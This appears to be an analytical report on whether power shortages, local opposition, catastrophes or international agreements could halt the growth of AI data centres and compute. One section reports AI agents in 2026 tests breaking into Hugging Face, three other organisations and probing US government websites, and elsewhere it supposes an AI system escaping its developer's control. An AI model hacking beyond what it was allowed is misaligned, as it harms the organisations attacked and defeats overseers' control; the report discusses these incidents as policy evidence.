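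The chip supply may slow the growth of the largest training runs sooner. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would go from using a quarter of it to all of it in about three years. After that, their use could grow only as fast as the chip supply. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts a sharper change, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Either way, total compute could keep expanding after growth in the largest training runs slows.

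Epoch AI's view of the main danger has also changed. In 2024 it listed political resistance to new power plants as a possible constraint, but thought that resistance might be possible to change. A year later, in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still considered the trends feasible, but named investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips and energy among the most credible reasons they might not hold.

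### The International Energy Agency's projection

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. Use by AI-focused sites rose 50 per cent. In November 2026 the IEA projected that the total would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 and that AI sites would account for about three quarters of the increase.

The IEA's projection for data centre electricity demand in 2030 barely changed between April 2025 and April 2026, rising from 945 terawatt-hours (The Star, *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*, 2025) to 950. Over the same period, companies greatly increased their spending plans. The IEA says supply chain shortages have made faster growth before 2030 less likely, but it thinks demand could exceed its projection after that, once suppliers have expanded.

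TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* gives the same outlook in terms of capacity. The world has about 120 GW of data centres and would add another 120 GW by the end of the decade. Together they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year if they ran at the industry's normal average of a little under half their rated power.

If these projections are right, compute will grow much more slowly than it has recently. In April the IEA expected AI sites to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, an increase of about 25 per cent a year. Epoch AI found that AI chips had long improved their work per unit of energy by about 28 per cent a year. At those rates, compute would grow by about 60 per cent a year, doubling every 18 months instead of every nine. Faster improvement in chips would raise that figure. But even at 60 per cent, owners would add more compute each year than the year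 before, which is enough for the stronger version of the claim.

### Paying to get round a shortage

Electricity is such a small part of a data centre's cost that owners can pay far more for it than other customers can. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates the electricity bill for all American AI in 2028 at about $23 billion, a tenth of what Amazon alone plans to spend in 2026. In the model in *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), a developer keeps scaling up as long as the value of a more capable AI system grows at least as fast as the energy it needs, even if the extra electricity has to come from fossil fuels. Power costs begin to limit scaling if energy needs grow faster than value.

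The quickest alternative to a grid connection is to burn gas on site. Demand inside an AI data centre can swing by more than half its rated power within a second, and generators sometimes fail, so the IEA estimates that a site needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than it uses. At the price Epoch AI gave in 2024, about $900 per kilowatt, the generators for a one-gigawatt site would cost $1.2–1.5 billion, or 3 to 4 per cent of Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion for the whole site. Even if turbines cost three times as much, a developer would still pay for them to open a year earlier.

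But the developer still needs gas turbines. By August 2026, developers planned about 180 GW of gas plants linked to American data centres, nearly as much gas capacity as the European Union has. Satellite pictures showed that about a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects only 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres worldwide by 2030. When turbine factories are full, a buyer who bids more only gets turbines ahead of someone else. Higher bids increase the supply only after manufacturers expand, and manufacturers have to believe the demand will last before they do.

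Reactors offer even less before 2030. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the owner plans to restart a closed reactor. A restart adds electricity, but it requires a closed plant in good enough condition. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant that was already running, so the deal added no power to the region. Two utilities challenged it because they thought it would let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs. Google has signed a deal for small reactors that nobody has built yet.

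Building abroad doesn't always shorten the wait. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. The IEA finds that planned projects in Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support. The Gulf can build faster, according to the Carnegie study, but every country needs the same chips and much of the same power equipment.

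A data centre in orbit would need neither a grid connection nor a county's permission. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) reports that after the Texas election in November, Musk, who also runs the rocket company SpaceX, wrote that data centres in space looked like an attractive alternative. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about three square kilometres of solar panels, assuming 25 per cent efficiency and constant sunlight. Space has no air or water to carry away heat, so it would also need about one square kilometre of radiators at room temperature. Rockets would have to lift all of this along with the chips, which would still wear out or become obsolete within years. Orbital data centres are therefore unlikely to relieve a power shortage this decade, and they can't relieve a shortage of chips.

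### What data centres do to household bills

Power companies run their cheapest plants first and add more expensive ones as demand rises. In a competitive market, the last plant they need sets the price for all of them. A new data centre can therefore raise everyone's price by bringing a more expensive plant into use.

Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, simulated how data centres affect wholesale electricity prices in the United States. They estimated the running costs of more than 3,000 generating units, calculated which units would meet demand most cheaply each hour, and then repeated the calculation without the data centres. They found that by 2025, data centres had raised wholesale prices by 2–6 per cent on average. The increase was about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10 per cent, in the region around Virginia, but less than $1 in Texas, which had built a lot of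 new supply.

If utilities passed on the full increase in wholesale prices, data centres would add about $50 a year to the bill of an American household, which uses about 10 megawatt-hours annually, around Virginia and $5–20 on average nationwide. By 2028 the average would be $50–200 in the more moderate scenarios, which raise wholesale prices by around 20 per cent. Prices would rise by 50 per cent if developers built everything they had announced and ran it constantly at full power, but Kay and colleagues consider that highly improbable. New power lines, which their model leaves out, could raise bills further, or lower them if data centres paid a large share of the grid's fixed costs.

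Evidence from actual bills points to larger local effects. *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices* (Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci, 2026) found that ten more data centres raised an area's retail electricity prices by 13 per cent, and one very large site raised them by 4 per cent. Households paid more of the increase than businesses. The paper compared areas with different amounts of existing fibre-optic cable. Data centres tend to be built near these cables, so when AI investment surged nationally, areas with more fibre got more data centres for reasons unrelated to their current electricity prices. The estimates are reliable only if prices in those areas would not have risen faster anyway, which is uncertain because many of them are also growing quickly.

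Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle seemed to find the opposite. States where electricity demand jumped between 2019 and 2024 had lower prices overall, and spending on poles, wires and disaster protection explained most of the increases elsewhere (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are new data centers boosting electricity prices?*, 2025). But companies may have chosen states where power was already cheap, and a state average can hide a sharp rise around one cluster of sites. Much of the AI build-out also came after 2024.

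The findings are consistent if the effect depends on spare capacity. A large, steady customer helps to pay for plants and lines that are partly idle, but forces the utility to build where supply is tight. Olivier Darmouni, Clemens Lehner and Yuqi Zhang, who studied plans for 420 American developments, also expect a modest national effect with much larger costs in a few regions (HEC Paris' *AI data centers amplify grid and energy price risks*). In Ireland, a report for two campaign groups estimated that data centres had cost the average household an extra €360 between 2015 and 2023, or about €40 a year (CUSP's *The Cost of Data Centres* (2026)).

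Developers could afford to compensate people for costs of this size. Paying a million households $100 a year each would cost $100 million, about 1 per cent of the $8.3 billion that a gigawatt of data centre capacity has to earn. But people also object to the water use, the noise and the loss of farmland, and many resent having had no say, so construction might not continue even if states made data centres cover the increase in bills.

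### Bans, caps and pauses

Local resistance grew quickly in 2025. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of data center projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. It then counted $98 billion from March to June 2025, with eight projects blocked and nine delayed, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). Some of the increase came from developers proposing more projects. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) reported that towns or counties in at least 14 states had imposed moratoria by December.

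On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that many of the measures are narrow. In the Midwest, the most common was a cap on a site's power, usually 25 megawatts, which allows an ordinary data centre but not a 1,000-megawatt AI site. Others only pause approvals for a set period, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have permits.

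Other totals differ because they cover different periods. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives the full-year count by the election website Ballotpedia, in which 46 of the 47 measures decided by 4 November favoured limits.

*The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, reports that about 266,000 people voted on the local moratoria, mostly in small places, and that 77 per cent of them supported restrictions. National polls suggest that many other places would vote the same way. An August survey found that 75 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*, 2026). A campaign group estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1, so money has been much less effective at winning local consent than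 at buying electricity.

Data centres also mattered in races for office. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports a post-election poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Because the answer covers both AI and data centres, some of these voters may have cared more about jobs than about power lines. Slade and colleagues, writing for the campaigning news outlet More Perfect Union, count six winning governors who had backed moratoria and at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had supported a national moratorium.

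### The Texas pause

Texas matters most because it has about a quarter of the planned American build-out (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). On 3 August 2026 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who had supported the industry a few months earlier, stopped new data centres from connecting to the state grid and ordered an audit. He later suspended their air-quality permits too. La Razón's *Centros de datos en Texas enfrentan futuro incierto tras victoria demócrata* (2026) notes that he did not declare a formal moratorium, and that the permit suspension and the audit were due to end within months.

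When the pause began, developers were seeking grid connections for data-centre projects totalling more than 400 GW. That is over three times what the IEA expects the world to add by 2030, so developers would never have built most of them. The pause delayed the serious projects, but construction already under way could continue. A photograph in Bickerton's report shows work on the Stargate site in Abilene more than three weeks after Abbott's order.

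Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to stop all new approvals. The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026) reports that she wants the halt to last until the state has laws to protect residents. She takes office on 19 January 2027, and the legislature meets the same month. She wants developers to pay for their own power infrastructure, protect local water and hire union workers. Large companies could meet these conditions, so the halt seems more likely to delay projects and raise their costs than to become a permanent ban. How long it lasts will depend on the legislature and on her legal powers.

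Drought, strain on the grid and rural anger at having no say seem to have mattered more than electricity prices in leading Texas to act before other large states. Kay and colleagues found that data centres had hardly raised prices there.

| Measure | Effect on construction |
|---|---|
| Local opposition, March–June 2025 | Stopped eight projects and delayed nine |
| 180-day moratorium near Atlanta, 2025 | Delayed a $17 billion project |
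| Texas pause, August 2026 | Delayed new connections, but not all work already under way |
| 25-megawatt caps, November 2026 | Stop future large sites in those places and may move them |
| Ten-year ban on sites using over 100,000 gallons of water a day, Kansas | Stops such sites locally, unless they use less water |
| Hinojosa's moratorium | Not yet in force |

### Would the projects go elsewhere?

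By the Carnegie study's figures, a year's delay reduces the value of an American site by only about a twentieth, so a developer that loses a site would usually do better to find another than to give up. This supports Shulman's view that somebody will always want the business. But a count of blocked projects doesn't show how many have moved, and finding out would require following each developer to its next site.

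When one town opposes a data centre, the developer can usually build it elsewhere, but opposition in many places at once removes those alternatives. Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre cluster, already has more planned projects than its grid can support. Resistance has also been strong in states that had welcomed the industry, such as Georgia and Indiana. The National Law Review says that sites with power and permits are becoming more valuable and may command higher rents, which suggests that developers cannot easily find equivalent sites.

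Developers had not moved their plans abroad on a large scale by August. The IEA found 11 GW of gas plants planned for data centres in Canada and 4 GW in the rest of the world, compared with 180 GW in the United States. Gas plans understate construction abroad because other countries rely more on renewable power and China relies more on coal. The figures still show how much American developers were counting on building at home.

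### What it would take to stop the growth

Suppose the amount of compute that companies plan to add grows by a factor of *g* each year. To hold additions at today's level, opponents would have to block a share 1 − 1/*g*ⁿ of that year's planned additions in year *n*. The table uses the growth rate implied by the IEA's projection and the recent growth rate of chip sales.

| Year | Share to block if additions grow 1.6-fold | Share to block if they grow 2.5-fold |
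|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 60% |
| 2 | 61% | 84% |
| 3 | 76% | 94% |

If the United States has half of the world's additions and none moved elsewhere, a complete halt in Texas would block about an eighth of the world total. Growth in additions would slow from 60 to 40 per cent for a year. A ban on all new American sites would block half of the world's additions. They would fall in the first year but pass their old level in the second if additions in the rest of the world kept growing at 60 per cent a year. That growth is doubtful, given the state of other countries' grids and the American limits on where chips can go, so a national ban could hold back the build-out for several years.

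A national moratorium on data centres is unlikely soon. Donald Trump strongly supports data centres and remains president until January 2029. Overriding his veto would take two thirds of both houses, or 357 votes if every member took part, and Slade and colleagues count at least 47 election winners who backed a moratorium. States can act without him, and the six governors Slade and colleagues count may try. China has no comparable elections through which voters could seek a ban.

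Opposition could do more damage through investors. Croucher quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who named the data-centre backlash among the causes of November's fall in technology shares. Lenders were already demanding much higher returns from data-centre projects, and they also have to consider that a half-approved site may never open. Local votes could then stop construction far from where they were held.

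Even a lasting ban on new sites would not stop compute from growing, because owners could replace old chips with better ones in existing buildings. If chips' energy efficiency improves by 28 per cent a year, Epoch AI's figure, the same power supply would support twice as much compute after about three years and more than four times as much after six. Domestic opposition could end the growth in new buildings without a treaty or a catastrophe, but governments would also have to restrict chips to stop compute from growing.

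## Which catastrophes would halt construction, and for how long

A catastrophe could destroy what companies need to build data centres, such as chip factories and power stations. Construction would then stop for a period that depended mainly on how quickly people could replace what was lost. A ban on new data centres would leave the factories and power stations intact, so companies could start building again soon after governments lifted it.

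Catastrophes can interrupt the build-out by disrupting the supply of chips or energy, turning the public against construction, or causing society to collapse. This section excludes financial crises because they would come from the market itself. The durations in the table are rough estimates.

| What breaks | Example | Likely effect on compute | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Blockade of Taiwan that leaves its factories intact | Close to a freeze | The blockade plus some months | Global, milder in China |
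| Chip supply | War that destroys Taiwan's factories | Close to a freeze, then a slowdown | 3–5 years | Global, milder in China |
| Energy supply | War in the Gulf | Slowdown, with shutdowns at damaged sites | Months to a few years | Mostly regional |
| Public permission | AI disaster that kills many people | Anything from a slowdown to a shutdown | Months to decades | Mostly national |
| Society at large | Pandemic like that of 2020 | Little or none | Not applicable | Not applicable |
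| Society at large | Nuclear war between major powers | Shutdown | A decade or more | Global |

### A blockade or war over Taiwan

Taiwan's share of advanced chip production depends on which chips count as advanced. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips, which process data, at 62 per cent, based on 2024 figures. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese government report, includes a forecast of 61 per cent for 2029, with the United States at 16 per cent. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) gives a figure of about 90 per cent for the chips that AI needs, but doesn't cite a source.

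For AI chips, the figure is probably nearer to 90 per cent. The lower figures include factories where Intel and Samsung make other kinds of processor. Nvidia couldn't quickly move its production there, because companies finalise most chip designs one to three years ahead. TSMC also dominates the 3-nanometre process that AI chips have been moving to in 2026. At the end of 2025, all of its advanced packaging plants were in Taiwan, so processors from its Arizona factory had to go there or to another company for packaging.

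The effect on compute depends heavily on which figure is right. If chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates they have since 2024, the latest year's chips make up 60 per cent of the stock. The table shows the effect in the following year if a conflict removed part of the expected supply.

| Share of AI chips lost | Additions compared with the year before | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|---|
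| None | 250% | 150% |
| 62% | 95% | 57% |
| 75% | 63% | 38% |
| 90% | 25% | 15% |

If the world lost 62 per cent of its AI chip output, companies would still add almost as much compute as they added the year before. If it lost 90 per cent, they would add very little, though total compute would still grow slowly while installed chips kept running. The 75 per cent row matches the fall in advanced electronics output outside China that Bloomberg Economics assumes in a war between the United States and China. That fall is larger than Taiwan's share of capacity because fighting would also disrupt shipping and materials for factories elsewhere.

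A blockade would do the least lasting damage. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks. Exports could resume once the blockade ended, though restarting them could take months if the factories had stood idle for lack of materials. Bloomberg Economics models a year-long blockade for simplicity but expects a real one to end much sooner.

If a war destroyed the factories, other countries would have to replace them. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Study identifies benefits and vulnerabilities of global semiconductor supply chain* estimated in 2021 that this would take at least three years and $350 billion. The money would be easier to find than the machines, since the four largest American technology companies plan to spend about twice that amount in 2026 alone. Spread over three years, the $350 billion would be about $117 billion a year, nearly three quarters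 of what the entire chip industry invested in 2025, and the firms that make chipmaking machines would struggle to fill so many extra orders.

TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that three years is optimistic. It began installing equipment in its first factory there in 2022 and reached mass production at the end of 2024. Its second factory was due to receive equipment in 2026 and should start mass production in the second half of 2027. Engineers and suppliers in Taiwan helped TSMC build both, and a war might kill them, trap them or put them under Chinese control. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Nvidia's newest AI system depends on 150 partners in Taiwan.

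Three to five years is therefore a reasonable estimate for how long annual additions would take to return to their pre-war level. Without the war, growth of 2.5-fold a year would have multiplied annual additions by 39 after four years, so a return to the old level would still leave them at less than 3 per cent of what they would have been.

Building more factories abroad reduces this risk, but slowly. The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026) puts TSMC's planned investment in Arizona at $265 billion, up from the $165 billion in the government report three months earlier. Donald Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the new factories are unlikely to make a meaningful difference soon enough, partly because Arizona is short of workers and water.

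China would suffer less than other countries from a war over Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war would cut China's supply of chips for manufacturing by 30 per cent. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that Chinese factories would be hard to stop without bombing them, but that their chips aren't yet very competitive. If China still relied on foreign chips when war began, the United States might keep its lead in compute even as both countries' growth slowed.

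Bloomberg Economics doesn't think a war over Taiwan is imminent, and considers a total blockade unlikely because it could easily lead to fighting. A war would cost about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 per cent of world output, in the first year. Investors would have much less money for data centres just as chips became unavailable. Earthquakes are a more ordinary danger, but Taiwan's factories have coped well with them so far. After a magnitude-7 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had most of its machines working again within a day.

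### The war with Iran and the energy supply

The 2026 war with Iran affected chipmaking by cutting the supply of helium. The Stimson Center reports that Qatar, which produced 34 per cent of the world's helium, had to stop production. Chip factories need the gas to keep air and other reactive gases away from their wafers, and the shortage was affecting technology companies by March.

Chip production still grew quickly, and sales at Nvidia and Broadcom rose sharply. Manufacturers evidently found other sources of helium, recycled more of it or drew on their stockpiles. The largest data-centre builders also raised their spending plans during the year.

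Qatar extracts its helium while processing natural gas, so a stoppage there can also reduce gas exports and raise fuel prices elsewhere. Data centres can absorb a large increase in gas prices. A modern gas power station burns about 7 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas per megawatt-hour. In a severe shock that raised the price by $10 per million BTU, a one-gigawatt site would pay about $610 million more a year, roughly 7 per cent of the $8.3 billion it needs to earn. A war that raised inflation and interest rates could cost owners about as much.

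The risk of attack is a larger problem for sites near the fighting. Developers went to the Gulf for fast permits and cheap power, but even a small risk can outweigh both. Suppose investors think a one-gigawatt site, which costs $41 billion, has a 2 per cent chance each year of being destroyed. The expected loss is $820 million a year, so even free power, which would save the site about $530 million a year, wouldn't make up for it.

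A developer that gave up on the Gulf could install its chips in another country if it found a site with power. The war could therefore halt construction in the Gulf without greatly reducing the computing capacity added worldwide, as long as chips were scarcer than sites with power. If power were scarcer, losing the Gulf would leave chips uninstalled until more power became available elsewhere.

A severe solar storm or a coordinated attack on the power grid could be more disruptive, because it might destroy many large transformers and shut down data centres across a country. Replacements take up to two years even in normal times, and hospitals and water systems would have a better claim to them than AI companies.

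### Pandemics and nuclear war

The pandemic of 2020 closed offices, shops and borders, and world output fell by about 3 per cent. Yet Amazon, Alphabet, Facebook (now Meta) and Microsoft increased their combined capital spending that year from about $71 billion to $98 billion, using Microsoft's financial years to June 2020 and June 2021. Amazon accounted for most of the increase and spent much of it on warehouses, while Alphabet's spending fell slightly. Microsoft's spending, a better guide to investment in data centres, rose by about a third as people worked, studied and shopped online.

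A deadlier disease, by contrast, could slow construction, because technicians can't run a chip factory or a power station from home, and a company that lost many of them couldn't train replacements quickly. If infections kept workers away for a few months, construction would slow for about that long. If the disease killed a large share of them, recovery might take years, as it would if TSMC lost its engineers in a war over Taiwan.

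Nuclear war between major powers would cause a shutdown. Chips that survived the explosions would lack reliable power, and governments would use the remaining electricity to keep people alive. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through hunger, because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Even factories in countries that were not attacked would lose customers and suppliers. Nobody can say how long the shutdown would last, but survivors would need food, medicine and ordinary electricity long before AI.

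### What accidents did to nuclear power

An accident can also stop construction without damaging much equipment, if people no longer want such facilities near them. Nuclear power is the best precedent, because many countries had to decide how to respond to its three famous accidents. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986, and a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

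| Country and accident | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Three Mile Island | Orders fell from about 40 in 1973 to 2 in 1978 | No new orders for almost 30 years, but operating reactors rose from about 70 to over 110 by 1990 |
| Sweden, Three Mile Island | 6 reactors operating and 6 more on the way | Voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, had 12 reactors by 1985 and had closed only 2 by 2010 |
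| Italy, Chernobyl | 3 reactors operating | Voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed all 3 by 1990 |
| France, Chernobyl | About 70% of electricity from nuclear power | Over 75% in the 1990s, with new reactors opening until 1999 |
| Ukraine, Chernobyl | Several more reactors under construction | Stopped new construction in 1990, allowed it again in 1993 and ran Chernobyl's last reactor until 2000 |
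| Japan, Fukushima | 54 reactors | None running by May 2012, and 14 restarted by the end of 2025 |
| Germany, Fukushima | 17 reactors, with closures already planned | Closed 8 in 2011 and the last 3 in 2023 |
| China, Fukushima | About 13 reactors | Paused approvals until late 2012, but had over 55 reactors by 2025 |

Most of the collapse in American reactor orders came before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident can't explain it. After the oil crisis of 1973, electricity demand grew more slowly, interest rates rose and reactors took longer to build. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The accident probably helped keep orders at zero afterwards. It also led regulators to demand safety changes at unfinished plants, which delayed them and raised their costs.

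High costs can also prevent a recovery, even when no accident is blocking it. American regulators approved two reactors at the Vogtle site in Georgia in 2012, less than a year after Fukushima. The reactors opened about seven years late and cost around $35 billion, up from an original estimate of $14 billion. Few utilities wanted to build more, although they were free to.

The closures in Japan, Germany and Italy are clearer evidence of the effect of fear, because a finished reactor is fairly cheap to run and its owner has little commercial reason to close it early. These reactors closed for political reasons, despite the money already spent on them. Germany had first planned its phase-out in 2002, so Fukushima mainly sped up a decision that already had wide support. The governments of France and China kept building because they badly wanted their own energy supply. Ukraine, where the worst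 accident happened, allowed new construction again after three years because it was short of electricity.

Public reaction to an AI disaster would probably vary between countries in the same way. One country might close data centres while another approved more. Trade would make this easier because a company in Italy could send its AI work to a data centre abroad, whereas an Italian household can't get most of its electricity from China.

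A halt in AI construction would take effect sooner than the halt in nuclear construction did, for two reasons. A large AI site takes one to three years to build, while reactors took a decade or so, which is why American utilities were still opening them 11 years after Three Mile Island. Reactors also run for 40 years or more, so a country that stopped ordering them kept most of its nuclear power for decades. AI chips last about six years, so a country that banned new ones would lose most of its compute within a decade.

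### AI incidents and training pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into three organisations during tests.

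In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed American government websites. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved a new model due for release in October.

The companies that pay for most data centres hardly reacted. Between July and October, the four largest spenders' combined guidance went from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion, and the small cut was due to Microsoft's late deliveries. Fitzgerald did make his trillion-dollar forecast for 2027 conditional on there being no "serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

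Short pauses in training leave very little compute unused. Suppose OpenAI has a tenth of the world's AI compute and uses half of it for training. If it stopped all training for two weeks, about 0.2 per cent of the AI compute available worldwide that year would go unused, or less if OpenAI used the free chips to serve customers. Companies would have reason to cancel a data centre only if a pause lasted long enough to change how much compute they expected to need in two or three years.

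AI and chip shares fell around the world in September after Dario Amodei called for slower development and other executives agreed. Market analyst Steve Sosnick, quoted by Investing News Network, warned of effects on the wider economy if the calls led to "a rethink of AI spending". Some investors moved their money from chipmakers to software and large technology companies. Chip shares recovered within about a week, helped by the success of Meta's new AI assistant, Muse.

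This is good evidence that calls for caution and temporary pauses don't stop construction, but we can't infer much from it about a real catastrophe. The hacking had not killed anyone or cut off any essential service, and investors could see it as a problem that better security would solve.

### The outages of November

The failures that began on Friday 13 November affected far more people. Microsoft's email and American air traffic stopped. JPMorgan Chase's banking services failed the following Monday, and Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages on Tuesday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*.

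Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, denied that the failures were a cyberattack and said organisations were repairing and upgrading old systems. Senator Mark Warner connected this work to AI, which finds security flaws so quickly that engineers have to install many repairs, or patches, at once. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Engineers often install emergency patches within hours, without full testing, and a faulty patch can disable the system it was meant to protect.

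The link to AI is much better supported for some outages than for others. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that officials had explicitly and publicly tied only the NSA's outage to AI. Clayton said the agency had been patching a flaw that researchers found with heavy use of AI, though the agency itself cited routine maintenance. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Warner's office also blamed faulty patches for the banking outages, while JPMorgan said only that it had found a software bug. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and said AI was not involved. The aviation authorities gave several explanations, then admitted they didn't know the root cause.

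Clayton told Congress there was no sign that the outages were related. Some outside experts doubted that so many failures in one week were a coincidence, but Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common cause was very unlikely.

This confusion can affect whether the public permits further construction. After Chernobyl, people knew that a reactor had exploded. After a disaster caused by software, people can argue for weeks over whether AI was involved, and a company that denies it was may be right.

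The practical response may even increase demand for compute. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. The bank therefore has good reason to buy AI that can write and test the patches. If attackers also use AI, doing without it would make the bank less safe.

### Would a limited disaster bring lasting restraint?

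Some people who want governments to limit AI expect a "warning shot", a disaster that kills thousands of people but leaves society working, to convince the public that the danger is real. They think politicians would then accept limits they had rejected before.

Nuclear accidents support part of this argument, because fear led Germany, Italy and Japan to close valuable reactors, and Japan has still not restarted most of its own. Americans were already voting against data centres in 2026, so opponents of the build-out would start with some public support. After a disaster that people blamed on AI, a state that had only paused new sites might well ban them.

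But the accidents happened at power stations, and no government thought that having fewer power stations would make it lose a war. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison where governments see AI as a source of military strength. The destruction of Hiroshima in 1945 showed what an atomic bomb could do, and the Soviet Union responded by speeding up its own bomb project.

Later tests did bring some restraint. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Public alarm grew, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. But they kept testing underground, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled over the next two decades or so. After an AI disaster, governments might similarly ban one dangerous kind of training or take control of the most capable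 models, while building more data centres than before.

The two-country model by Roussel and colleagues helps explain why a disaster could push governments either way. In the earlier example, each country would honour a joint pause if it put the harm from losing control of AI above about 159 points. A disaster would probably raise both governments' estimates of that harm, which favours a pause. But suppose it also showed that AI could disable a rival's power grid, so that each country now valued a safe loss at −50 points instead of zero. The threshold would then rise to about 290 points. If both governments' estimates of the harm rose from 100 points to 250, they would still race, despite being more afraid of the technology.

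Whether a catastrophe halts construction therefore depends largely on who people blame. If a company's own system escaped its control and killed people, with no enemy involved, governments would have a clear cause to act on and little reason to think that more AI would have protected them. The country where it happened would probably restrict AI, and others might follow. If a hostile state or a terrorist group had used AI to cause the same deaths, voters would probably demand better defences, which would need chips. A government could then restrict private companies and still finance data centres for its armed forces, so construction would continue but rely less on the market.

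## Whether governments could agree on a limit, check it and keep it

Even a government frightened by an AI disaster would hesitate to restrict its own compute unless it could see its rivals doing the same, so an agreement needs checks that work even when a state tries to cheat. It also needs leaders who want a limit. In 2026, researchers had made much more progress on the checks than diplomats had made on agreeing to a limit.

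### Why chips are easier to count than software

Anyone can copy a trained AI model onto a few hard drives, and nobody can tell from outside a building what software runs inside it. Chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that production of GPUs, the chips that run most AI, depends on TSMC, ASML and the only three makers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Inspectors at a few plants could count nearly every new AI chip.

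Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. They need a high-capacity power connection, and all the electricity they use turns into heat that the owner has to remove.

Governments mainly want to know whether anyone is building dangerous AI, and counting chips is only an indirect way to find out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might approve AI systems based on evidence that they are safe. It uses limits on training compute instead because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write such a rule. A state could obey a compute limit and still build dangerous AI by finding better methods.

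### Checks from the factory to the running program

The simplest check is a registry in which owners declare their chips and where they keep them. No international registry exists, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Finding the chips themselves is harder. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers only the largest sites and locates 15 per cent of the chips.

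A registry would have to be extremely accurate. If it missed 1 per cent of 20.2 million chips, somebody could secretly hold 202,000. To rule out a hidden cluster of 1,000, it could miss no more than one chip in 20,000.

Supply-chain accounting compares the chips that factories made with the chips that owners registered. Inspectors would follow each chip through production, testing, packaging and installation, and if one went missing, they would know that somebody had diverted it. Koopmanschap and Barten think that this is technically feasible today and that no country could build a secret factory for leading AI chips in the next few years. Manufacturers already keep production records, but no international body collects them.

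This accounting misses chips sold before it begins, so starting early matters. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, chips that predate the accounting will make up only 16 per cent of the total after two years. Governments could begin counting without agreeing to a limit, and doing so would make any later limit much easier to check.

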